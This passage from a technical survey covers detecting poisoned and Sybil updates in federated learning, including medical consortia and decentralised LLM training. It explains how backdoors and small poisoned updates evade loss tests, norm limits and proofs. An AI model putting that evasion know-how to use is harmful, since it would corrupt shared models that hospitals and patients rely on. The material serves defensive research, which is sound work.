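With a threshold of 0, the server rejects the poisoned update, but it also rejects the rare-disease centre's update, which almost halves the loss for the patients the model serves worst. If 5 per cent of the test patients had the disease instead of 1 per cent, the centre's update would score +0.041, twice the general hospital's score. The result therefore depends on which patients are in the test data. Lowering the threshold to −0.01 would let the server accept the centre's update, but an attacker could then get slightly harmful updates accepted in every round.

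### Removing the updates that do the most damage

Testing an update alone ignores the rule that will combine it with the others. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes a test that takes this rule into account. For each participant, the server computes the combined model with and without that participant's update and compares the two error rates on test data. It then removes the $c$ updates that increase the error rate most, where $c$ is the largest number of attackers it expects, and combines the rest. A second version uses loss instead of error rate, and a third removes every update that either of the first two would remove.

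They tested all three with 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, training a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The server had 100 test examples. The attackers designed their updates against Krum in the first row and against the trimmed mean in the other two. The figures are the final model's error rates, in per cent.

| Combining rule | No attack | Attack | With error test | With loss test | With both |
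|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |

The loss test worked better, probably because it is more sensitive. With 100 examples, the error rate can only move in steps of one percentage point, whereas the loss changes whenever the model becomes more or less confident. The loss test removed the effect of the attack for the trimmed mean and the median. It failed with Krum, perhaps because Krum selects a single update, so leaving out any of the others changes nothing. If the server leaves out the selected malicious update, Krum may pick a near-copy from another attacker, and the impact again looks small.

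The error test raised the median's error from 19 to 25 per cent. Fang and colleagues explain that such tests may remove honest updates. The server always discards $c$ updates, even when nobody attacks. *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (2025) points out that the server seldom knows the right value of $c$ in advance.

A hundred examples are also too few for some tasks. In Tertulino and colleagues' hospital data, a random sample of 100 admissions would contain about two deaths, and roughly one sample in nine would contain none.

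### Scoring updates on a fresh sample

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already used loss to rank updates. After all the updates have arrived, the server draws a few new examples and gives each update the score

$$\mathrm{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the current model, $u$ the gradient that a participant sends, $\gamma$ the step size, $f_r$ the loss on the fresh sample, and $\rho$ a small constant. The last term penalises large updates, because honest updates can more easily cancel a small mistake. The server drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. Attackers can't tailor an update to the sample, because the server draws the sample only after they have submitted their updates.

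Zeno doesn't need an honest majority. If $b$ is at least the number of attackers, every update that survives scores at least as well as some honest update, so one honest participant is enough for the guarantee. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on 20 machines training on CIFAR-10, with only four examples per test. Without attackers, training was as fast with Zeno as with plain averaging, and they report that Zeno did better than averaging, the median and Krum when most machines were faulty.

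The guarantee assumes that the server's examples represent all participants' data. Xie and colleagues extend it to participants with different data, but they let the server hold the entire data set, which a federated server by definition doesn't have. Even then, the remaining error grows with the share of updates the server discards.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published in 2021, uses the server's data for training instead of testing. The server collects a small, clean "root" data set and trains on it in each round, which gives a reference update $u_0$. Each participant's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, with negative values set to 0:

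$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\big)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and takes the weighted average:

$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i$$

Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and a hospital sends (3, 4). The server shrinks the update to the reference's length, giving (0.6, 0.8), and gives it a weight of 0.6, the cosine of the angle between them. An update of (−1, 0) gets no weight, and neither does (0, 2), which is at right angles to the reference. The server may therefore ignore a hospital that has learned something absent from the root data, even if its update doesn't worsen predictions for the patients in that data.

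Cao and colleagues reported that with fewer than 100 root examples and 40 to 60 per cent of participants malicious, FLTrust trained models as good as those FedAvg trained without an attack. The median and Krum withstand far fewer attackers, but FLTrust requires the server to have root data that resemble the participants' data.

These methods also need more computation than statistical rules. In a comparison in *Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation*, ordinary federated learning took about 485 seconds, Krum took 500 and the median took 510. FLTrust took 650 seconds, and FedVal, which tests updates on validation data, took 670.

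### Why a backdoor can pass

A backdoor can leave ordinary test accuracy almost unchanged, because few or no test examples trigger it. If a backdoor targets green cars and 10 of 10,000 test photographs show them, mislabelling all ten lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The attacker can also train on the ordinary task, so that the update lowers the test loss and scores well.

*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model that reads handwritten digits performed on ordinary digits and on the attacker's task. A white box in the corner of the picture triggered the backdoor. Without an attack, FedAvg reached 99 per cent accuracy. In one run with the backdoor, it reached 98 per cent on both ordinary digits and the attacker's task. A gate that allowed accuracy to drop by one point would have let this model through.

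### Letting participants test the model

Participants together hold more varied data than the server, and some of them may have examples that expose a backdoor. BaFFLe, which Andreina and colleagues introduced in 2020, asks them to vote:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model and sends it to a random group of participants.
2. Each validator measures the candidate's error for every class of examples in its own data, and compares the changes with those between recently accepted models.
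3. A validator that sees an unusual change votes to reject.
4. If enough validators vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and keeps the previous model.

Measuring errors by class can reveal damage that overall accuracy hides. If only the error for cars rises, the average over ten classes may barely change, but a validator will notice the change in that class. BaFFLe, which uses this check, detected every backdoor on CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, with false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. However, it tests the combined model, so a rejection discards the honest updates too and doesn't identify the attacker. An attacker could therefore stall the training by sending detectable backdoors in every round.

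CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues (2024), has validators use their own data to run each participant's model separately. They compare the activity of the models' hidden layers, which perform the intermediate calculations between input and prediction. A backdoor can alter this activity even on inputs without the trigger. The server groups similar votes to limit the influence of dishonest validators, then removes the models identified as poisoned. In several scenarios with evenly and unevenly distributed data, CrowdGuard removed every poisoned model and kept all the others.

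Sending one hospital's model to another creates a privacy problem, because a model can reveal information about its training data. CrowdGuard therefore runs the inspection inside trusted execution environments, so that validators can't copy the models they examine. This requires every hospital to have suitable hardware.

### Who should hold the test data?

| Who tests | Representativeness | Privacy | Harm from dishonest validators |
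|---|---|---|---|
| Server, on its own data | Limited to the records it can collect | Somebody must give the server real records | A corrupt server can approve anything |
| All participants, on their own data | Covers every participant's patients | Records stay in place, but participants may see each other's models | Attackers can vote for poisoned updates and against honest ones |
| Rotating committee | Changes with the members | Fewer participants see the models in each round | A dishonest majority controls that round |

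Testing updates on data held by the server is the simplest option if the consortium has suitable public records or if patients have agreed to share theirs. Otherwise, the consortium has to collect patient records centrally, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

A committee reduces the work, but its makeup depends on chance. Suppose three of ten hospitals are malicious and the server draws five validators, who decide by majority. Of the 252 possible committees, 21 contain all three attackers, so the attackers have an 8.3 per cent chance of controlling the vote. If the server draws a new committee in each of 50 rounds, they will control about four rounds on average and have a 99 per cent chance of controlling at least one. If it keeps the same committee throughout, they have an 8.3 per cent chance of controlling all 50 rounds and otherwise control none. Rotation is therefore safer only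 if a single bad round does limited damage, for instance because the server also clips updates.

Honest validators can also misjudge an update. If an update harms predictions for children and only one of ten hospitals treats children, the other nine will see nothing unusual. Giving every hospital a veto would solve this, but any attacker with a veto could then stop the training.

*TriGuard-FL*, a design from 2026, is meant to work without shared test data. Each participant compares its own records with a statistical profile of everybody's data and leaves out those that differ too much from it. In the published algorithm, each participant also calculates its own trust score, and the server corrects the updates of participants with low scores instead of discarding them. The design deals with attackers who poison their data but run the software correctly. An insider who controls the software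 could report a false score. The related 2025 design in *Fortifying Federated Learning* assumes that training and the data check both run in a trusted execution environment, which would prevent this. Both designs may also leave out the records of patients with rare diseases, because those records differ greatly from the shared profile.

### Putting the test into a ledger's rules

A blockchain can be used to choose which model to accept. In RFC, a system by García-Márquez and colleagues, participants belong to separate pools, and a coordinator called a miner combines the updates in each pool. The network scores the pools' models on validation data, and the winning miner adds the best one to the ledger as the starting point for the next round. The network never tests individual updates. Separating the pools provides the protection, because an attacker in one pool can't affect the models from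 the others.

The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with 75 participants per round, and some attackers reversed their labels. The table gives final accuracy in per cent when the ledger selected models by loss. Single-server systems have no pools, so their last two columns show two runs under the same conditions.

| System | No attack | One pool attacked | All pools attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with FedAvg | 97 | 10 | 10 |
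| Pools with FedAvg | 96 | 96 | 16 |
| One server with Krum | 84 | 82 | 84 |
| Pools with Krum | 84 | 84 | 84 |

If the attackers are all in one pool, choosing the best model works very well. If every pool contains an attacker, all the FedAvg models are bad and the ledger can only choose among them. The pools with Krum withstood this attack, but so did a single server with Krum, which suggests that Krum provided the protection. Krum also lowered accuracy by 12 points when nobody attacked. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, adding pools raised final accuracy from 84 per cent with Krum alone to 89 per cent. García-Márquez and colleagues also ensured that at least one pool always met the conditions its combining rule requires, such as Krum's limit on attackers. Nobody could guarantee this in practice.

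The evidence on backdoors is harder to interpret. When the pools used FedAvg and one pool was attacked, the digit model still reached 79 per cent accuracy on the attacker's task. García-Márquez and colleagues consider the attack unsuccessful because the loss on that task was 5.42, compared with 0.05 on ordinary digits. They conclude that the model gave the attacker's answers with low confidence, so a confidence threshold could filter them out.

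That conclusion doesn't follow if the loss is standard cross-entropy. When a model chooses the attacker's label out of ten, that label has a probability of at least one tenth, so the loss on that example is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The 79 per cent of examples where the model gave the attacker's answer therefore contribute at most 1.8 to the average of 5.42, and the rest must come from the 21 per cent where it gave another answer. The model may have been fully confident whenever it gave the attacker's answer, in which case a confidence threshold would let those answers through.

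With a ledger, no single server chooses the winning model, and the choice stays on record. The ledger doesn't make the validation data more representative, and if those data are public, attackers can study them.

### Open training on public text

Deciding who may hold the test data is easier when all the data are public. Some projects let anyone with the hardware help train a language model, without approving or identifying them first. Participants train on public web text, and a validator can take its test examples from the same collection. This setup lacks the main feature of federated learning, which is training on private data, but the validator still has to judge updates from strangers.

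*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scoring system called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in tokens. In each round, a validator does the following:

1. It checks that updates arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares two values per tensor to see whether each participant's model is in step with its own. Each time a participant fails, the validator multiplies part of that participant's score by 0.75.
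2. It picks a few participants at random and measures how much each one's update lowers the loss on randomly chosen text.
3. It ranks these participants against one another and adjusts their long-term ratings. It uses ranks because the raw loss scores vary widely from round to round.
4. It repeats the loss test on text that it had assigned to that participant for the round. An update should help more on this text than on random text if the participant really trained on it.
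5. It multiplies the long-term rating by a running average of the results of step 4. The participants with the highest scores contribute equally to the model, and payment rises with the square of the score above the lowest one.

Step 4 is meant to catch copying. Everyone can see the updates, so a participant could download someone else's and resubmit it. The copied update would help about equally on the copier's assigned text and on random text, so the copier's running average would stay near zero. For the same reason, one person who registers ten identities can't profit by sending the same update ten times. Squaring the scores also discourages participants from splitting their hardware between identities. One participant who scores 10 above the lowest earns 100 shares, while ten who each score 1 above the lowest earn 10 in total.

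The first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 per cent on three standard tests, compared with 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9 for a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Each round combined 15 updates, but the validators could run the loss test on only five participants, so at least ten updates went into the model without that test. Gauntlet therefore relies mostly on a participant's record, and someone with a good record can send a harmful update before their score falls. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rescale all updates to the same length to limit the damage.

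They also ran simulations, in which a participant that trained on twice as much text correctly received a higher rating and one that had fallen three rounds behind received a lower one. Neither participant was trying to poison the model. Like other loss tests, this one can miss backdoors, so a participant could apparently train honestly, add a backdoor and still get paid.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same system later trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active at a time and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It used updates from at most 20 participants at a time and also left out weak or faulty ones, so the difference isn't a count of attackers. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,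 compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests. The run shows that open participation need not ruin a large model, at least when each participant is expected to have eight graphics processors, which makes false identities expensive.

Little public information is available about actual cheating. According to Learn Bittensor, a community guide to the network, validators penalise participants who copy other people's updates and those whose improvements work only on their own data. Lidin and colleagues report filtering out submissions that looked like copies, but they do not claim to have caught a deliberate poisoner.

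Participants also have to trust the validators. Several validators score contributions and put up tokens as a deposit, but in the 2025 system the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of top participants and the saved copies of the model. Even with open registration, participants still depend on organisers. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, announced in April 2026 that he was leaving Bittensor.

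Gauntlet needs every participant to hold a complete model. Other systems split the model into stages, and each participant computes a few layers and passes the results on. A participant's effect on the loss then depends on the others in the chain. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose sampling different routes through the participants and using the resulting losses to estimate each participant's contribution. *SENTINEL* (2026) instead tracks moving averages of the values passed between stages and looks for unusual values. Its detection scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, were above 90 per cent in realistic training scenarios. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught attacks that greatly increased the loss more often than weak ones.

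## How can an update be checked if the server may not see it?

Nearly all the update checks described so far require somebody to read each hospital's update. Hospitals may have good reason to refuse. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, point to attacks that reconstruct private training examples from the updates alone. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but the server then can't run Krum, a median or a loss test, which need the individual updates.

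### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send the values 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999. One hospital in the pair adds this number to its value, and the other subtracts it. A and B agree on 170, A and C on 500, and B and C on 310. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so 1,009 becomes 9 and −806 becomes 194.

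| Hospital | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +170 +500 | 672 |
| B | 3 | −170 +310 | 143 |
| C | 4 | −500 −310 | 194 |

The server adds the three numbers and gets 1,009, which wraps around to 9, the sum of the true values. Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. A masked number on its own could stand for any value, so the server learns nothing from A's 672. The sum does reveal a little, because if A and B work together, they can subtract their own values from 9 and learn that C sent 4.

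In a real system, each pair of hospitals agrees on a key and uses it to derive a mask for every parameter. If a hospital drops out after the others have masked their updates, some masks no longer cancel, so the protocol lets the server reconstruct the missing masks.

Suppose C wants to do damage and uses 400 instead of 4. It sends 590, which looks no more suspicious than 194. The sum becomes 405 and the average 135 instead of 3. The server can see that the average is absurd, but not which hospital caused it, and discarding the round would also discard the honest updates.

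C can get the same result by using an honest value but adding an extra 396 to its masks. The original secure aggregation protocol doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees the privacy of the inputs but not a correct sum.

### Proving one fact about a hidden update

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true, without revealing anything else about the data. If the statement is false, the proof has only a tiny chance of passing.

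Many such proofs start with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The hospital can't change the numbers inside, and the server can't read them. The server then sends a randomly chosen question about those numbers. An honest hospital can answer any question, but one that lied can answer only a few, and it had to commit to its numbers before it knew which question it would get. In practice, the hospital computes the question itself by hashing its commitments, so it can produce the whole proof without waiting for the server. It can't predict the hash, so it still has to commit before it knows the question.

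RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, uses commitments that the server can add together without opening them. For example, if a hospital's update is (3, 4), its norm is 5, and the hospital can prove that the norm is within the server's limit of 6 without revealing the update.

1. The hospital commits to 3 and 4.
2. It also commits to their squares, 9 and 16, and proves that each is the square of the matching number from step 1.
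3. It proves that each parameter is smaller than the limit.
4. The server adds the two commitments to squares, which gives a commitment to 25. The hospital proves that the number inside is below 36, the square of the limit.

The server learns that the norm is below 6, but not that it is 5.

Step 3 is needed because the arithmetic wraps around, so a large parameter can have a small square. If it wraps at 1,000, the square of 500 is 250,000, which becomes 0. An attacker could send (500, 0) and truthfully prove that its squares add up to less than 36. The proofs that rule this out cover every parameter separately and take most of RoFL's computing time.

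RoFL's commitments also contain the masks, so the server can check that the masks add up to the total it removes. If they don't, the check doesn't show which hospital used the wrong masks, so the server abandons the round and tries again with other participants. That works for phones, but a federation of ten hospitals has few other participants, and one hospital could apparently stall the training this way. If a hospital fails the proof about its norm, the server knows which one it is and discards only that update.

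### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 parameters, creating RoFL's proof took 157 seconds on a participant's machine if it was powerful and 514 seconds if it was weaker. The server spent 19 to 20 seconds on each participant. Each upload grew to 75 megabytes, 72 times its unprotected size.

RoFL can also limit the size of each parameter instead of the norm, which lets the server check only a random sample of parameters. The server picks the sample after a hospital has committed to its update, and asks for proofs about those parameters alone. If at least 0.5 per cent of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 out of 262,000 has a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling reduced the participant's time from 154 seconds to 9 and the server's from 19 to 3. An attacker who needs to change only a handful of parameters could escape detection, although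 Lycklama and colleagues think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated. Sampling doesn't work for the norm, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around.

In a full training run with 48 participants and an image model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone and 131 seconds with the sampled checks. A round with the full proof of the norm would have taken an estimated 2,250 seconds. Compressing the updates cut that time to 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 85 to 82 per cent.

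### Letting the participants verify one another

RoFL is designed mainly to limit the size of updates. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can enforce any public test of a single update that can be written as a series of additions and multiplications, such as a limit on the norm or a comparison with a reference that the server computed from public data. Krum and the median are not tests of this kind, because they compare private updates with one another.

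In EIFFeL, the participants do the checking:

1. Each participant splits its update and its proof into encrypted shares, one for every other participant. If the system is to withstand $m$ malicious participants, any $m + 1$ shares are enough to reconstruct the original, but $m$ shares reveal nothing.
2. Every participant checks the shares it has received and computes a short summary of each proof from them.
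3. The server combines the summaries. It uses an error-correcting code, so it gets the right answer even if some participants lie.
4. The participants add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs only the total.

All the summaries are public. If the server tries to leave out a hospital whose proof was valid, the hospital can show the record to the others, and they all stop. The system also removes bad updates instead of just detecting them, so an attacker can't halt the training by sending one in every round.

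EIFFeL requires that fewer than about a third of participants be malicious. With ten hospitals, the exact limit is two. It also needs the identity checks from earlier sections, because a server that could invent participants would collect enough shares to read everyone's updates.

With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a model to read handwritten digits as accurately as one trained without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per iteration. The benchmarks mostly used updates of only 1,000 values. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of values in an update and with the square of the number of participants, since each participant processes a share of every other participant's update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore compress updates before checking them.

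### Splitting each update between two servers

The proofs take much less computation with a second server. A hospital that wants to send 4 might send 713 to one server and 291 to the other. These add up to 1,004, which becomes 4 when counting restarts at 1,000, but each number alone is random. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two then combine their totals. Prio, a system from 2017, introduced this approach along with a way for the servers to check the hidden values.

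The wrap-around problem also affects checks on the norm here. To deal with it, earlier methods had participants send every bit of every parameter separately, which increased the amount of data at least sixteenfold. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a random test. The servers first check that the sum of squares, after any wrapping, is within the limit. They then need to rule out that the sum wrapped, so each parameter is multiplied by −1, 0 or 1 at random and the results are added up. An update with a small norm gives a small total, but one with a norm large enough to cause wrapping will probably give a large total. After enough repetitions, an attacker has almost no chance of passing. The participant only has to prove that these totals are small, however many parameters the model has.

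Sending a million parameters this way takes 8 megabytes, and PINE adds 0.49 per cent, or about 39 kilobytes. The overhead shrinks as updates grow, from 22 per cent for 10,000 parameters to 0.13 per cent for ten million. PINE's check is also exact, whereas an earlier protocol with little overhead could accept updates 50 times the limit.

| System | What a participant proves | Who checks it | What it requires | Measured cost |
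|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Norm or largest parameter is below a limit | One server | A server that carries out the checks honestly | 262,000 parameters: 157 seconds per participant for the norm, 75 megabytes |
| EIFFeL | Update passes a public test | Other participants, supervised by one server | Fewer than about a third of participants malicious | Digit model, 100 participants: 2.4 seconds per iteration |
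| PINE | Norm is below a limit | Two servers together | Servers that do not collude | 1,000,000 parameters: 39 extra kilobytes |

If PINE's two servers collude, they can add their shares and read every update. Researchers disagree about whether a system that relies on two independent servers is practical. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call it unrealistic. If Meta wanted to train a model on its users' data, an independent organisation would have to run the second server and do as much computing as Meta, for a model it may have no use for. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit. Rothblum and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, note that others have used the Prio approach in practice. By 2023 it was also the basis of a draft standard for private measurement at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),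 which develops internet standards.

A hospital consortium may find this easier than Meta would. Its members are already independent institutions that all want the model, so a university hospital and a public health agency could run one server each. The servers would need separate administrators, because a single contractor with access to both machines could combine the shares.

Newer designs build on these systems or prove something stricter. VeilFL relies on PINE, and WhiteCloak builds on ACORN, a protocol that, according to Mishra and colleagues, needs keys or masks shared between pairs of participants, which VeilFL avoids. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) has participants prove that their model $w_i$ is close to a reference model $w_S$, which the server trains on its own clean data:

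$$\lVert w_i - w_S \rVert \le \tau_e \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(w_i, w_S) \ge \tau_c$$

The limit $\tau_e$ applies to distance and $\tau_c$ to direction. The direction check is weaker than it looks because it compares complete models instead of changes. Suppose the shared model is (10, 10), the server's training moves it to (10.1, 10), and an attacker moves it to (9.9, 10). The two changes point in opposite directions, yet the cosine between the complete models is 0.99995. Subtracting the shared model from both before computing the cosine would fix this. The participants also receive the reference model and both limits, so an attacker knows exactly how much its model can differ from the reference and still pass.

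### Within the limit but still harmful

A proof about the norm has the same effect as norm clipping, except that the participant shortens its own update and proves that it did. This check would reject C's 400 but accept any harmful update below the limit.

The operators first have to choose a limit on update length without seeing the updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that participants openly report the length of their updates and that the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. The reports need no proof, because the median tolerates false ones from almost half of the participants. If each hospital multiplies its update by its sample count before masking it, the limit also caps the influence a hospital can gain by using a false count. However, a large honest hospital then has no more influence than a small one.

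Lycklama and colleagues tested such a limit in a digit-recognition experiment where 30 of 3,383 participants took part in each round. Without a limit, a single attacker made the model classify 7s as 1s by making one update 30 times larger in a single round. With a suitable limit, the attack failed even when the attacker took part in every round, because the honest participants had plenty of 7s in their data and kept correcting the model.

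The attacker then targeted only 7s written in the European style, which were rare in the honest participants' data. With the limit in place, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a similar attack that labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds to work as often. Few updates from honest participants corrected these errors, so small changes could build up. An attacker can also create a rare case by adding a mark to ordinary pictures. No limit on update size can prevent such backdoors without also stopping the model from learning about genuine rare cases, such as patients with an unusual disease.

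Lycklama and colleagues still recommend limits, because an attacker in a large phone federation would need to control more than 1 per cent of all devices to be selected consistently. This reasoning doesn't apply to hospitals, since a malicious hospital takes part in every round. One hospital in a federation of ten also has three times the share that the attacker had in the digit experiment.

An attacker with five identities can also push five times as far as an attacker with one, and all five proofs will be valid.

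### Can a hospital prove that it trained correctly?

A stronger proof would cover the training itself. The hospital would commit to its data, then prove that it started from the current shared model, carried out every training step as instructed, and submitted the result. This would prevent it from inventing an update, even a small one.

*Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning* (Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ZK-RBFL, a system meant to provide such proofs. Each client encrypts its update with homomorphic encryption, which lets the server combine updates without decrypting them. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which another client checks, and a blockchain records the submission. In a test, ten simulated clients trained a small image model to classify brain tumours from 7,023 scans. The final model classified 94.22 per cent of cases correctly. Creating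 a proof took 361 seconds and checking it took 0.12 seconds, so a client that created one in each of the 20 rounds would spend about two hours on proofs.

In the algorithm that Ghanta and colleagues publish, the client runs its finished model on its own validation data and proves that the model achieves the accuracy the client claims. They write that the proof shows the client trained the model correctly, but it covers none of the training steps. A lazy client, which they list among the threats they want to stop, could return the shared model unchanged and still prove that it is accurate.

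The client also picks the validation data, so it can choose easy examples, and ZK-RBFL rewards this by giving more weight to clients with higher accuracy. The published proof apparently doesn't cover the encryption step. If so, a client could prove the accuracy of a good model and submit a different one, because the server's hash and signature checks only show that the client signed the encrypted file.

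The experiments don't test any of this. In them, up to four clients underperformed, and the system did much better than standard federated learning because it gave those clients less weight. An attacker planting a backdoor would keep its accuracy high, so this weighting would probably not reduce its influence.

Proving the training itself would take far more work. In this experiment, each client made 30 passes per round over at most about 700 scans, so a full proof would have to cover up to about 21,000 predictions, along with the calculations that adjust the model after each batch of scans.

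Even a perfect proof of training would not establish that the data are genuine. Suppose a hospital swaps the labels "tumour" and "no tumour" in its records, commits to them and trains exactly as instructed. The proof is valid because every step is correct, but the update is poisoned. Lycklama and colleagues found that attackers who only changed their data and otherwise followed the protocol were similarly effective at planting the rare-case backdoors. To close this gap, someone other than the hospital, such as a laboratory that signs each diagnosis, would have to vouch for the records, and the proof would have to cover those signatures too.

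### Checking updates inside an enclave

The server could instead check the updates inside an enclave, a trusted execution environment whose contents the server's operator can't read. Google proposed a similar environment for handling updates from phones. As in that design, each hospital uses attestation to confirm which program will handle its encrypted update. The program then checks the updates and releases only the combined model. Ghanta and colleagues cite a 2022 system that combines encrypted model parameters inside an enclave.

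The program inside the enclave works on unencrypted updates, so it can run Krum, FLAME or a loss test at close to normal speed. It can also compare updates with one another, which neither RoFL nor PINE can do. These checks have the same weaknesses as they do outside an enclave.

In exchange, the hospitals have to trust several things that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on:

- **The chip.** A design flaw, or a stolen manufacturer's key, could let the operator read the updates or fake the attestation. The operator also has physical access to the machine and may learn something from its timing or power use.
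- **The program.** Attestation identifies the code but doesn't establish that it is safe. Somebody the hospitals trust has to review it and confirm that the reviewed version is the one running.
- **The output.** If the operator can run the program twice, once with hospital C and once without, it can subtract one result from the other. In the earlier example, the sums would be 9 and 5, which reveals C's 4. The program must therefore refuse to process the same updates again in a different combination, even after a restart.

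The operator can also switch the machine off or withhold a hospital's update before it reaches the enclave.

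## How do identity checks and update checks compare under the same attack?

Most poisoning experiments test either an identity gate or an update check. Tertulino and colleagues tested both against the same Sybil identities, using their ten simulated hospitals. They call their gate TBFL (Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning).

### A registry of hospitals and updates

TBFL keeps its list of approved hospitals in a registry, a program that runs on a blockchain. An issuer, such as a licensing board or a health ministry, vets each hospital and signs a credential containing the hospital's ledger address, an issue time and an expiry date.

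Anyone may submit the credential to the registry. The registry accepts it only if the issuer's signature is valid, the credential has not expired, and it is newer than the last credential or revocation for that address. Without the last condition, someone could undo a revocation by resubmitting an old credential, since credentials on the ledger are public.

In each round, the hospital trains the model and sends the registry a SHA-256 hash of its new parameters. The registry records this hash, called a commitment, if the hospital's address is on the list. The hospital sends the parameters directly to the server, which combines only updates that match a recorded commitment from the same sender. A hospital therefore can't swap its update after committing to it, and nobody else can submit one in its name. The hash covers only the parameters, so the commitment would not reveal a change to the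 declared sample count.

The training experiments used a simpler registry, in which the issuer enters the approved addresses itself. In separate tests, the full version rejected forged, borrowed, expired and resubmitted credentials, as well as commitments from a hospital whose credential the issuer had revoked.

The proof that no update without a valid credential reaches the model assumes an honest issuer, secure cryptography, a reliable ledger, and a server that combines exactly the updates the registry admitted. Trusting the server is a strong assumption for a design meant to reduce reliance on a single operator. A dishonest server could ignore the registry and add its own updates, and the ledger would not show it.

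### Three kinds of Sybil

The data are 546,028 adult admissions, involving 223,452 patients, from the research database MIMIC-IV. The ten honest hospitals take part in all 50 rounds. From round 10, 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils join them, making up 17, 33, 50 or 60 per cent of participants. They behave in one of three ways:

- Identical Sybils all send the same list of random numbers.
- Varied Sybils each add their own random noise to a shared list, so that they resemble one another less.
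- Label-flipping Sybils train in the normal way on 5,000 real records from an honest hospital, but with death and survival swapped. This attack requires access to real patient data.

The researchers tuned the trimmed mean and Krum to the true number of Sybils, as far as each rule allows. A real server would not know this number, so the results favour those two rules.

The table shows the AUC after round 50. "Held" means that the AUC stayed close to its level without an attack, and "failed" means that it fell far below that level. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.874 for the gate with FedAvg and 0.893 for the median.

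| Defence | Identical, 33% | Identical, 50% | Varied, 33% | Varied, 50% | Label-flipping, 33% | Label-flipping, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg alone | 0.568 | failed | | | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.892 | 0.500 | held | 0.792 | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | held | below 0.5 | held | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | held | below 0.5 | held | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | held | 0.880 | | | 0.737 | 0.202 |
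| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.464 | failed | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Gate with FedAvg | 0.873 | 0.873 | held | held | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Gate with median | 0.893 | 0.893 | | | | |

The gate refuses Sybils whatever they send, so the gate with the median should score about 0.893 in the other four columns too.

### Which assumption each defence lost

FedAvg has no protection when attackers control a large share of the averaging weight. Two identical Sybils lowered its AUC to 0.826, and five lowered it to 0.568.

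The median, the trimmed mean and Krum assume an honest majority. They worked while Sybils were in the minority, but all three failed when Sybils sending identical updates reached 50 per cent. The median produced a model that gave every patient the same score, so its AUC was exactly 0.500. Krum selected one of the identical updates because the distance between them is zero.

Varied Sybils did less damage to these rules. Their noise spread them far apart, so the honest updates formed the tightest group. Krum scored 0.897 as a result, even though half the participants were attackers and its guarantee no longer applied. The median and the trimmed mean lost about 0.1 because the Sybils' separate noise partly cancelled out.

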